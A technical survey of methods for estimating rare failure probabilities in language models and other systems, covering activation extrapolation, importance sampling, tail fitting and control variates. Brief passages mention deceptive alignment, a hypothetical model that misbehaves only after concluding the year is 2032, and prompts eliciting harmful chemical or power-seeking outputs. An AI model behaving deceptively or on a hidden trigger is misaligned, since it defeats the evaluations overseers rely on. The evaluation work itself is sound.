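Their main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), assumes that two parts of the model's activations vary independently, but does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It uses the vector v that the model computes just before a final matrix converts it into one logit per token. The method has four steps.

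1. Whiten the activations. Run the model on n random inputs, record each v, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ, and replace each v with u = A⁻¹(v − μ). The coordinates of u have mean 0 and variance 1, and are uncorrelated with each other.
2. Choose a direction. Some region S of the whitened space contains the activations that make the model output the target token. Let d be the unit vector that points from the origin to the nearest point of S. If u were Gaussian, that point would be the likeliest activation to produce the target.
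3. Split each u into a part along the target direction, a = (d·u)d, and a remainder, b = u − a.
4. Recombine. Pair every a with every b, including those from different runs. This turns n activations into n² candidates, and the fraction of candidates that fall in S is the estimate of p.

With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion candidates, but the program doesn't have to check each one. The model picks the target token if its logit is higher than every other token's, and each of these comparisons is a linear condition on u. For a fixed b, the values of a that satisfy all the conditions therefore form a single interval. The program sorts the values of a once, then uses the sorted list to count how many fall in the interval for each b.

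The gain over plain sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a toy case in which a and b are independent standard Gaussian variables. If failure requires a + b to be very large, most failures occur when both are moderately large, and each of these events has a probability of roughly √p. The method then needs about 1/√p runs, or 32,000 when p is 10⁻⁹. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000 runs. If failure depends on a alone, recombining gains nothing, and the method needs a billion runs, as plain sampling does. In the language models they tested, b had 511 dimensions and a had one, so the choice of d mattered a great deal.

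### Uncorrelated parts that are not independent

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, which guarantees independence only if they are jointly Gaussian. Suppose that a and b are both 0 on 999 of every 1,000 inputs, and that on the remaining input each is +1 or −1, with the signs set by separate coin flips. They are uncorrelated, since they have the same sign as often as opposite signs. If failure requires both to be +1, the true failure rate is 1 in 4,000. But recombination estimates it as 1 in 4 million, because it mostly pairs a +1 with a 0 from another run.

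The error can also go the other way. Suppose the pair (a, b) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then a and b are again uncorrelated and never both +1, but one candidate in 16 has both at +1.

Overestimates seem to be more common on real language models. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test on the same models and tokens and found that QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They suggest this is due to the heavy tails of language-model activations, in which a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. Whitening rescales these dimensions but can leave them heavy-tailed and dependent on each other.

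Wu and Hilton found direct evidence that the error is mainly bias. When they gave QLD many more runs than its normal budget, its accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off below that of the methods based on importance sampling. The remaining error probably comes from the independence assumption, because an uneven split between a and b only adds variance, which the extra runs would have removed.

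### Four methods on the same tokens

Wu and Hilton's study was the first systematic comparison of such estimators on language models. It used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions over sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. Three distributions consisted of different kinds of Python code. The other five consisted, respectively, of hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words, capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed", and a pattern-completion prompt with random words in the gaps. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

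For each model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. In two of the 24 combinations, fewer than 256 tokens qualified, so they used all of them. The square of the 65,536-run budget exceeds 10⁹, so QLD had a chance of detecting even the rarest tokens.

Both of the competing methods use importance sampling, with weights that correct for the altered input distribution:

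- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each token independently, but favours tokens that raise the target's logit. It measures this effect from gradients, averaged over sampled inputs, and updates the distribution after each batch.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, guided by the gradient, and it accepts or rejects the change so that the walk spends more time on inputs with a high target logit. Unlike ITGIS, it can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

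Wu and Hilton scored all the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of p. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷, the best report is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under the squared error of the logarithm, a common alternative, the best report would be 10⁻⁶. Wu and Hilton also tried this loss and got qualitatively identical results.

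The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. "Constant" is the best single number for all tokens and stands in for plain sampling.

| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two, probably because larger models respond more to interactions between tokens. QLD lost much of its advantage over the constant as model size increased, and it was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution (Spanish words on the one-layer model).

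Even the best methods were inaccurate. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11. Losses also varied widely around these averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the pattern-completion prompts and 2.30 on one kind of Python token, where the constant had a loss of 2.49.

One reason to be cautious about the ranking is that ITGIS and MHIS need a fresh set of runs for each target token, while QLD reuses one set for all of them. Estimates for 256 tokens would take 65,536 runs with QLD and nearly 17 million with ITGIS.

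A larger problem is how zeros are treated. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton transformed each method's raw output x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution, testing each token with constants fitted to the others. The constant b replaces every estimate of zero with a plausible small probability. Parulekar and Liu point out that choosing b requires the true probabilities of similar tokens, which an evaluator would not have. When they retested the methods without this adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD did not. Their own method, which applies splitting to activations, was less biased than QLD.

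Extrapolation does not have to find an input that causes the failure, an advantage that these tests could not show. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only during training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but training it to lower an estimate from activations might work on failures that no search can find.

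These results all cover one-token outputs and independently drawn input tokens. A developer worried about one particular token could block it. The failures that matter usually involve long answers to natural prompts, for which the evaluator may have only a score.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Extreme value theory concerns the largest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem concerns averages. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes its main result for single variables, which is that above a high threshold, the tails of many distributions approach the same family of curves, called generalized Pareto distributions. For a threshold h, a scale s and a shape ξ,

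Pr[score > h + y, given score > h] ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large scores are relatively common. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible score. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/s), an exponential tail. The theory applies only to scores above the threshold, so only that small part of the sample is useful for extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues applied this idea to the elicitation probability r(x), the chance that prompt x produces a failure. They converted it to the score ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)) and assumed that the tail of ψ is exponential. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extended it to rarer prompts.

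For example, suppose that on the line, one prompt in 100 has r(x) of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. Assuming it shrinks by the same ratio with every tenfold step in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. If a prompt counts as a failure when r(x) exceeds 0.5, the evaluator can estimate the failure probability by using the line to find how rare such prompts are.

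Jones and colleagues justify the exponential tail partly by analogy with pretraining, where a language model's loss falls as a power law in the amount of optimisation. They suggest that trying more prompts resembles adding optimisation steps. Extreme value theory also allows the other two kinds of tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured r(x) as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a single pass through the model being tested gives this probability exactly. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest r(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the line's forecasts with those from a Gaussian fitted to all the scores.

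The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the Gaussian's by 2.4. The line came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% share describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the Gaussian's in 72%.

The methods differed more clearly in their forecasts of how many prompts exceed a given r(x), which are closer to a failure probability. As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the line's average error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the Gaussian's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets, which cancels out noise but not bias, halved the line's error and hardly changed the Gaussian's. The Gaussian was evidently the wrong shape, and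 more data only fitted its centre more precisely.

Jones and colleagues found a similar result for system prompts that might lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Their frequency forecasts were off by 1.05 orders of magnitude with the line and 4.10 with the Gaussian. They never extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have required too many prompts. They also drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution and gave no intervals for their forecasts.

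A fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability that a judge would call the answer harmful, for 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They used a random 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, with 25 paraphrases per request, almost every request must have appeared in both.

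In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the straight line on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with chatbots, and found a worse problem. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set.

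They divide the forecast error into three parts:

- Noise comes from fitting a line to a handful of scores. With ten scores and the usual way of plotting them, it makes forecasts too high on average, which may help explain why most of the errors in the original study were overestimates.
- Curvature arises if the tail is not exponential. A heavier tail makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high.
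- The evaluation set may lack a rare kind of input that deployment contains. This makes the forecast too low, sometimes by a great deal.

If common inputs carry no information about the rare kind, changing the fitted curve cannot fix the last problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores would lie on the fitted line. In a game where a model had to guard a password, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while recalibrating the forecast cut it less than sixfold. The training needs a safeguard against making the model more predictable but worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method cannot help an evaluator who has to estimate a model's failure rate without changing the model.

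### Detecting a wrong shape

An evaluator can test whether the assumed shape fits the observed tail if the tail contains enough data. In the mixture described earlier, the fitted Gaussian predicts that 28 of 100,000 runs will have a margin more than 3.5 units above the mean, while the true distribution gives about 63, so the difference would be obvious. With 1,000 runs, both expected counts are below one.

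The shape of a tail cannot be established from the ten highest scores. An estimate of the shape parameter ξ from k scores above the threshold has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.3 for k = 10 and ξ = 0. Suppose 1% of scores exceed the threshold, and failure starts 6.9 scale units above it. The failure probability is 10⁻⁵ if ξ = 0 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ if ξ = 0.3. If ξ = −0.3, it is zero, because the tail ends below the failure level. With 500 scores, the standard error falls to 0.045, and values of ξ within one standard error of zero give probabilities from 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Fixing ξ at zero, as Jones and colleagues did, makes the forecast much steadier, but ten scores are too few to test that choice.

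*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) sets out checks for claims that two models' tails differ in shape, and most of them suit extrapolation too. The tail should contain at least 500 scores, the fitted curve should pass a goodness-of-fit test, and the estimate of ξ should change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left only 100 scores in the top 5%, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The fitted curves passed the goodness-of-fit test each time. With 30,000 prompts, ξ was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of a good fit when the sample is small, because there may be too little data to reveal a poor one.

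Those high values of ξ were themselves misleading. Zhou's scores were toxicity probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 and pile up near that limit. At 30,000 prompts, the test rejected the fit for three of the four models. After converting each probability s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and using only the top 1% of scores, Zhou found values of ξ between −0.18 and 0, and all four models passed. The apparently heavy tails had come from the scale of measurement. (The top 1% contained only 300 scores, however, which is below Zhou's own minimum.)

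Another useful check is to vary the number of scores used in the fit. Schwarzer and Niekum note that using more scores reduces noise but also extends the fit further into the body of the distribution, which increases the error if the tail is curved. Forecasts from 10, 50 and 200 scores should agree to within their noise if the tail is straight. A steady drift in one direction as the number of scores changes means the straight-line fit is probably wrong.

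The most direct way to check an extrapolation is to predict a rate high enough to measure by counting. An evaluator with 100,000 runs can fit the curve to 1,000 of them and predict how often the margin will exceed a level that the full sample exceeded 50 times. For QLD, the equivalent is to estimate the probabilities of more common tokens first. This check can expose a bad method, but success at 10⁻⁴ is only weak evidence of accuracy at 10⁻⁹, since QLD's overestimates grew as the tokens became rarer.

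All these checks use only sampled inputs, so they cannot detect a rare kind of input missing from the sample. Hilton's hypothetical model, which misbehaves only once it concludes that the year is 2032, could have perfectly Gaussian margins on every other input. The fit would then pass every check, but the estimate could still be too low by many orders of magnitude.

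## Correcting a cheap approximation with a few expensive runs

Cumulant propagation and extrapolation both take their answer from an approximation, so an error in the approximation becomes an error in the estimate. An evaluator can instead count failures, as in plain sampling, and use the approximation only to correct for chance in which inputs were sampled. Statisticians call an approximation used this way a control variate. Its errors then reduce efficiency but do not bias the estimate. For rare failures, however, a control variate often improves efficiency only slightly.

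### Cancelling the luck of the draw

The earlier system fails once in 100,000 runs, and its flag fires on one input in 10,000. In 100,000 runs, the evaluator expects ten flagged inputs. If 14 turn up, the sample is riskier than usual and probably contains too many failures, so the control variate lowers the estimate.

Let f be the verdict on a run (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and g the approximation's output for the same input. The estimate is

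mean(f) − β × (mean(g) − E[g]).

Both means are over the n runs, E[g] is the true average of g over the input distribution, and β is a weight that the evaluator chooses. Over many repetitions the bracket averages zero, whatever g is. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any g and β fixed in advance, even if g is useless. Its variance is

(Var[f] − 2β Cov[f, g] + β² Var[g]) / n,

which is smallest when β = Cov[f, g]/Var[g]. This is the slope of the regression line of f on g, and Bocquet-Nouaille, Morio and Bobbia (2025), in *Control variates for variance-reduced ratio of means estimators*, trace the method to a 1965 text that called it a regression estimator. With the best β, the variance is (1 − ρ²)Var[f]/n, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. The correction thus removes a share ρ² of the variance, and each run is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) plain runs.

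For the flag, the best β is about 0.09. Suppose the 100,000 runs contain 14 flagged inputs and one failure. The plain estimate is 10⁻⁵, and the correction subtracts 0.09 × (4 × 10⁻⁵), leaving 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. If there were no failures, the corrected estimate would be −3.6 × 10⁻⁶. Probabilities can't be negative, but rounding every such result up to zero makes the estimate too high on average.

### When the approximation's average is unknown

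Evaluators seldom know E[g] exactly. They can estimate it by evaluating g on extra inputs without running the system. The extra inputs are essential because, as PyApprox's *Approximate Control Variate Monte Carlo*, a software tutorial, points out, estimating E[g] from the same n inputs makes the bracket exactly zero. If the evaluator computes g on r times as many inputs as there are runs, including the runs' own inputs, the variance left is a fraction

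1 − ((r − 1)/r) × ρ²

of plain sampling's. With r = 10, the correction achieves 90% of the possible reduction. A million evaluations of the flag would therefore be enough for 100,000 runs. The estimate remains unbiased because both averages of g have the same expected value. An evaluator who takes E[g] from an approximate formula instead loses that guarantee.

Engineers call this multifidelity Monte Carlo. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes how it uses many runs of cruder simulations, such as ones on a coarser grid, to correct the estimate from a few runs of a detailed one. Each cruder model gets its own weight, and a formula divides the available computing time among the models.

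In machine learning, the same idea appears as prediction-powered inference (PPI). The expensive observations are usually human labels, and a model's predictions of those labels serve as the approximation. PPI averages the predictions over a large unlabelled set, then adds the average of label minus prediction over a small labelled set. Rearranging this gives the control variate with β = 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses β to reduce the variance. According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers in survey sampling and causal inference had independently developed the same estimator.

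### Precision times recall

For a rare yes-or-no failure and a yes-or-no flag, ρ² has a simple form. The probability that an input is flagged and also fails is p × recall. The flag's firing rate is p × recall/precision. When both rates are small, Cov[f, g] is approximately p × recall, Var[f] is approximately p, and Var[g] is approximately the firing rate. Therefore

ρ² ≈ (p × recall)² / (p × p × recall/precision) = recall × precision.

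Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, prove this limit and give an exact formula for any failure rate.

The example flag has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.09, so ρ² is 0.081. Even the best correction removes only 8% of the variance, which lowers the relative standard error after 100,000 runs from 100% to 96%. The flag is highly informative, but it does not distinguish between the roughly ten flagged inputs in the sample, and most of the variance comes from chance in whether none, one or two of them fail.

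With β = 1, as in the original form of PPI, the correction raises the variance to 9.2 times that of plain sampling. The estimate then depends on f − g, which is nonzero whenever the flag is wrong. In ten million inputs, the flag makes 920 errors (910 false alarms and 10 missed failures), compared with 100 failures. The table shows how the result depends on the flag.

| Recall | Precision | Variance left, best β | Variance left, β = 1 | Plain runs that one run is worth, best β |
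|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 92% | 920% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 100% | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 20% | 5.3 |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

With β = 1, the correction helps only if more than half of the flagged inputs fail. A hundredfold gain requires recall times precision to reach 0.99, and a flag that accurate could nearly replace the runs. An evaluator who can adjust the flag's threshold should maximise the product of recall and precision. A flag that catches half the failures with 50% precision removes three times as much variance as the original flag.

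The amount of compute the flag uses also matters. By Peherstorfer and colleagues' formula for comparing methods at equal total compute, a correction with ρ² = 0.081 beats plain sampling only if one evaluation of g takes less than about 2% of the compute of a run. A score computed from activations before the system generates its answer could meet this condition, but a second language model that has to read the whole answer might not.

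Chen, Guo and Li (2026) note in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that when f and g are both binary, the best-weighted correction already reaches the theoretical limit on efficiency. This limit applies when the evaluator draws the runs at random from the original distribution, so getting a much more precise estimate from the same flag and the same number of runs requires choosing the inputs differently.

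### Scores instead of flags

A score can remove more variance than a flag by separating the inputs most likely to fail from the rest. Suppose that, of the 1,000 flagged inputs in every ten million, the 100 with the highest scores contain 80 failures and the other 900 contain 10. If g is the failure rate in each group (0.8 in the first, about 0.01 in the second, and almost zero for unflagged inputs), the correction removes 64% of the variance, compared with 8% for the flag.

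Iyanda and Arief derive an upper limit on ρ² for any g computed from a given set of features. If η is the true probability of failure given those features, the limit is Var[η]/(p(1 − p)), and only η or a linear rescaling of it reaches that limit. For rare failures, the limit is roughly the average of η over the inputs that go on to fail. A hundredfold gain therefore requires features that predict the typical failure with about 99% confidence.

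This matters for language models that sample their answers. If g depends only on the prompt, then η cannot be more informative than r(x), the chance that the prompt produces a failure. A score based on the prompt can remove at most half the variance if every dangerous prompt fails half the time, and none of it if all prompts fail at the same tiny rate. A low-compute judge that reads the answer could avoid this limit.

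Large gains are much more common when the expensive runs measure a continuous quantity. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used simulations to improve estimates of real-world robot performance. In one test, they estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle using 138 real driving episodes at intersections, each with a matching simulation, and 781 further simulations. The simulated and real distances had a correlation above 0.9, and the correction cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Plain sampling would have needed 807 real episodes to reach the same variance.

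The same method barely helped on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues used 200 paired trials and 400 extra simulations to estimate how accurately the robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. They then set aside 50 of the paired trials to train a function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left fewer trials for the estimate, and the overall variance reduction was about 6%.

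Two continuous measurements can be highly correlated while the rare failures they define are only weakly correlated. Iyanda and Arief prove that if an approximation and the true margin are jointly Gaussian and imperfectly correlated, a threshold on the approximation becomes useless as failures become rarer. The two quantities can match closely on ordinary inputs and still differ on which inputs are extreme. Even when their correlation was 0.98, the best threshold removed 54% of the variance at a failure rate of 10⁻³ and 38% at 10⁻⁶.

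### A test on rare power outages

Iyanda and Arief tested learned control variates on a simulated power line that supplies an electric vehicle charging station. Each simulated day had a temperature and a demand forecast, and 15% of days had a storm. The simulator added internal noise and reported an outage if the peak load exceeded a limit. The researchers set this limit to give outage rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶.

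The table shows the share of variance that each of five control variates removes. The first is a threshold on the demand forecast, which acts as a Gaussian approximation of the load. The second is a threshold on temperature. The next two are models that predict the load from all three features, one linear and one using boosted trees (many small decision trees added together). The last is the true outage probability given the features, which sets the upper limit on that share.

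| Control variate | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast threshold | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature threshold | 27% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Linear model | 40% | 41% | 43% | 40% |
| Boosted trees | 64% | 63% | 62% | 60% |
| Ceiling | 65% | 64% | 64% | 63% |

In repeated estimates with about 20 outages each, the errors matched the theory. The boosted trees cut the relative error from 21–24% to 13–14%.

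The choice of training runs mattered as much as the choice of model. The successful trees learned from 10,000 runs concentrated on hot days with high demand forecasts. When trained on 10,000 ordinary days instead, the same type of model removed 34% of the variance at a rate of 10⁻³, 5% at 10⁻⁴ and none at lower rates, because its training data contained no extreme days.

This case was favourable because the researchers designed the simulator and three visible features explained much of the risk. When they doubled the hidden noise, the ceiling fell from 64% to 38%. The correction also didn't change how the number of runs needed grows as failures become rarer. At an outage rate of 10⁻⁶, estimating the rate to within 10% with 95% confidence took 380 million plain runs, or 150 million with the boosted trees.

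### Language models as the cheap judge

Most applications to language models use a second model as a cheap judge and human labels as the expensive observations. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. On the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, even the best possible correction saved less than half the labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helped somewhat.

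The theorem is especially restrictive for rare failures. A system that fails once in 100,000 inputs is right 99.999% of the time, so the gain can exceed two only if the judge is wrong less than once in 100,000 inputs. The example flag agrees with the truth on 99.99% of inputs, but its gain is only 1.09. A flag that never fired would agree even more often, but it would be useless for estimating the failure rate.

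PPI works better when failures are common. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) applied it to R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations. Experts had marked the assistant's behaviour as risky in about 52.5% of them. A language-model judge put the rate at 65.5%, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts'. Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 expert labels and tried to recover the true rate. Intervals based on the judge alone usually missed it, while the corrected intervals contained it about as often as their confidence level implies. At a correlation of 0.59, PPI with 100 expert labels is at most about as precise as using 150 expert labels alone.

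*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* reports a larger saving. With a cheap failure labeller and PPI, its procedure needed an average of 896 true labels at a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 3,045 with true labels alone. The guarantee requires every real failure to have some chance of receiving a true label. An evaluator who checks only the outputs the labeller flags would violate this condition.

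Some corrections avoid fresh labels by reusing error rates measured elsewhere. *SCARCE* (2026) multiplies the flag's firing rate by its precision and divides by its recall. For the example flag, this gives 10⁻⁴ × 0.09/0.9 = 10⁻⁵, the true rate. But if a new group of harmless inputs also sets off the flag and doubles its firing rate, the formula doubles the estimate even though the true rate has hardly changed. A control variate with runs from the new population would only become less efficient.

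The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology, reuses recall and the false-positive rate instead:

(firing rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

This correction is fragile when failures are rare because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The example flag has a false-positive rate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, and overestimating this by 10% makes the estimated failure rate slightly negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found related problems even at ordinary error rates. When two models answered the same biology questions, a correction that assumed the judge was equally reliable on both ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to its stated coverage even as the judge got worse.

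### Fitting the correction to the runs it corrects

The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the evaluator chooses g after seeing the runs. In an extreme case, g could return 1 on each input that failed and 0 on every other input. Then f and g agree on every run, so with β = 1, mean(f) and mean(g) cancel and the estimate equals E[g]. This is almost zero because the inputs that failed in the runs are a negligible part of the distribution. Since f − g is zero on every run, the evaluator would report a failure rate near zero with almost no uncertainty, however many failures had occurred.

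AIVAT is a control variate for games such as poker. It uses a value function, which estimates how good each position is for a player, to subtract the effects of lucky cards and other chance events. *AIVAT* (2016) reported a threefold cut in the standard deviation, enough to reach the same statistical significance with a tenth of the games. Any value function leaves the estimate unbiased if the evaluator chooses it beforehand.

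In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this condition. They took 10,000 recorded hands played by professionals and the poker program Pluribus, and adjusted the value function to minimise the variance on those same hands. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand, with standard errors between 0.025 and 0.113. Poker players consider a rate of 0.1 immense, and the game is zero-sum, so the players could not all have been winning. When they optimised for statistical significance instead, they could "prove" either that a player had won or that the same player had lost. They conclude that evaluators should fix the value function before they see the data.

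Fitting only β does far less damage because β is a single number. Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues describe the resulting bias as generally negligible, and Iyanda and Arief show that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With few failures, the main problem is noise. For a yes-or-no flag, fitting β amounts to measuring the failure rate separately among flagged and unflagged runs, then averaging the two rates, weighted by how often the flag fires. In the example, only about ten of the 100,000 runs are flagged, so the noise in the fitted β outweighs the 8% gain and leaves the variance about 3% higher than with plain sampling.

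Iyanda and Arief likewise found that with only about two observed outages, the correction could increase the variance and the intervals were too narrow. They recommend waiting for at least 20 outages. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, observing 20 failures would take about two million runs.

The standard remedy is to split the runs, fitting g and β on one part and making the estimate on the other. Cross-fitting avoids wasting the first part:

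1. Divide the runs at random into halves A and B.
2. Fit g and β on A, estimate the new g's average on fresh cheap inputs, and use them to correct the estimate from B.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two estimates.

No run influences the function that corrects it, so both estimates are unbiased, and so is their average.

If the 100,000 runs in the example were split in half, the half used to train the flag would have a 61% chance of containing no failures to learn from. Iyanda and Arief avoid this problem by using separate training runs. These can come from any distribution, because the guarantee requires only that g be independent of the runs used for the estimate. An evaluator of a language model could similarly train a flag on failures that red-teamers had already found, then estimate the failure rate with new runs from the original distribution.

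## Using the approximation to choose which inputs to run

The control variate method draws inputs at random. In the running example, only about ten of the 100,000 runs use flagged inputs, and nearly all the others use inputs that almost never fail. Importance sampling uses the same flag to choose which inputs to run, then reweights the results.

### Reweighting a sample from an altered distribution

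Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the stated distribution, and Q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, from which the evaluator actually draws. As before, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

p = Σ D(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [D(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q, so the evaluator can estimate it by drawing n inputs from Q, running the system on each, and taking the mean of w(x)f(x), where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the weight. If Q makes an input 1,000 times as likely as D does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure.

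The identity holds only if Q(x) is positive for every input that D can produce and on which the system can fail. Q(x) can be zero for inputs on which the system never fails. If Q never draws some of the inputs on which it can fail, the sum omits those failures and the estimate converges to a number below p.

The ideal proposal is Q*(x) = D(x)f(x)/p, which draws only failures, in their natural proportions. Every run then has weight p, so a single run would give the exact answer, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing p and where all the failures are, so practical proposals are designed to approximate it.

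Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If a fraction r of the inputs drawn from Q fail, the variance of the estimate is

(p²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first term is large if Q rarely produces failures. The second depends on χ², which is zero when Q makes every failure more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more unequal. So Q can produce failures constantly and still give a poor estimate if those failures are all of one kind.

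### Turning a cheap model into a proposal

Engineers use a version of this called multifidelity importance sampling, which Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) review in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. The engineer runs a fast approximate model on many inputs and fits a smooth distribution, usually a mixture of Gaussians, to the inputs it predicts will fail. This distribution is the proposal for choosing inputs to the full model. The fast model affects only which inputs are sampled, and the full model's results determine which of them count as failures. Errors in the fast model therefore make the estimate less efficient but do not bias it, as long as the proposal can produce every input that D can.

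A proposal that draws only flagged inputs breaks this condition. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, replace the hard flag with a gradual tilt. If h(x) is the cheap model's margin, negative when it predicts failure, their proposal is

Q(x) = D(x) × exp(−ℓ tanh h(x)) / Z.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the tilt can favour one input over another by a factor of at most e^(2ℓ), about 10,000 for ℓ = 4.6, and it never reduces an input's probability to zero. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and estimating it requires running only the approximation. A larger ℓ produces more failures, but also gives a larger weight to any failure that the approximation did not predict.

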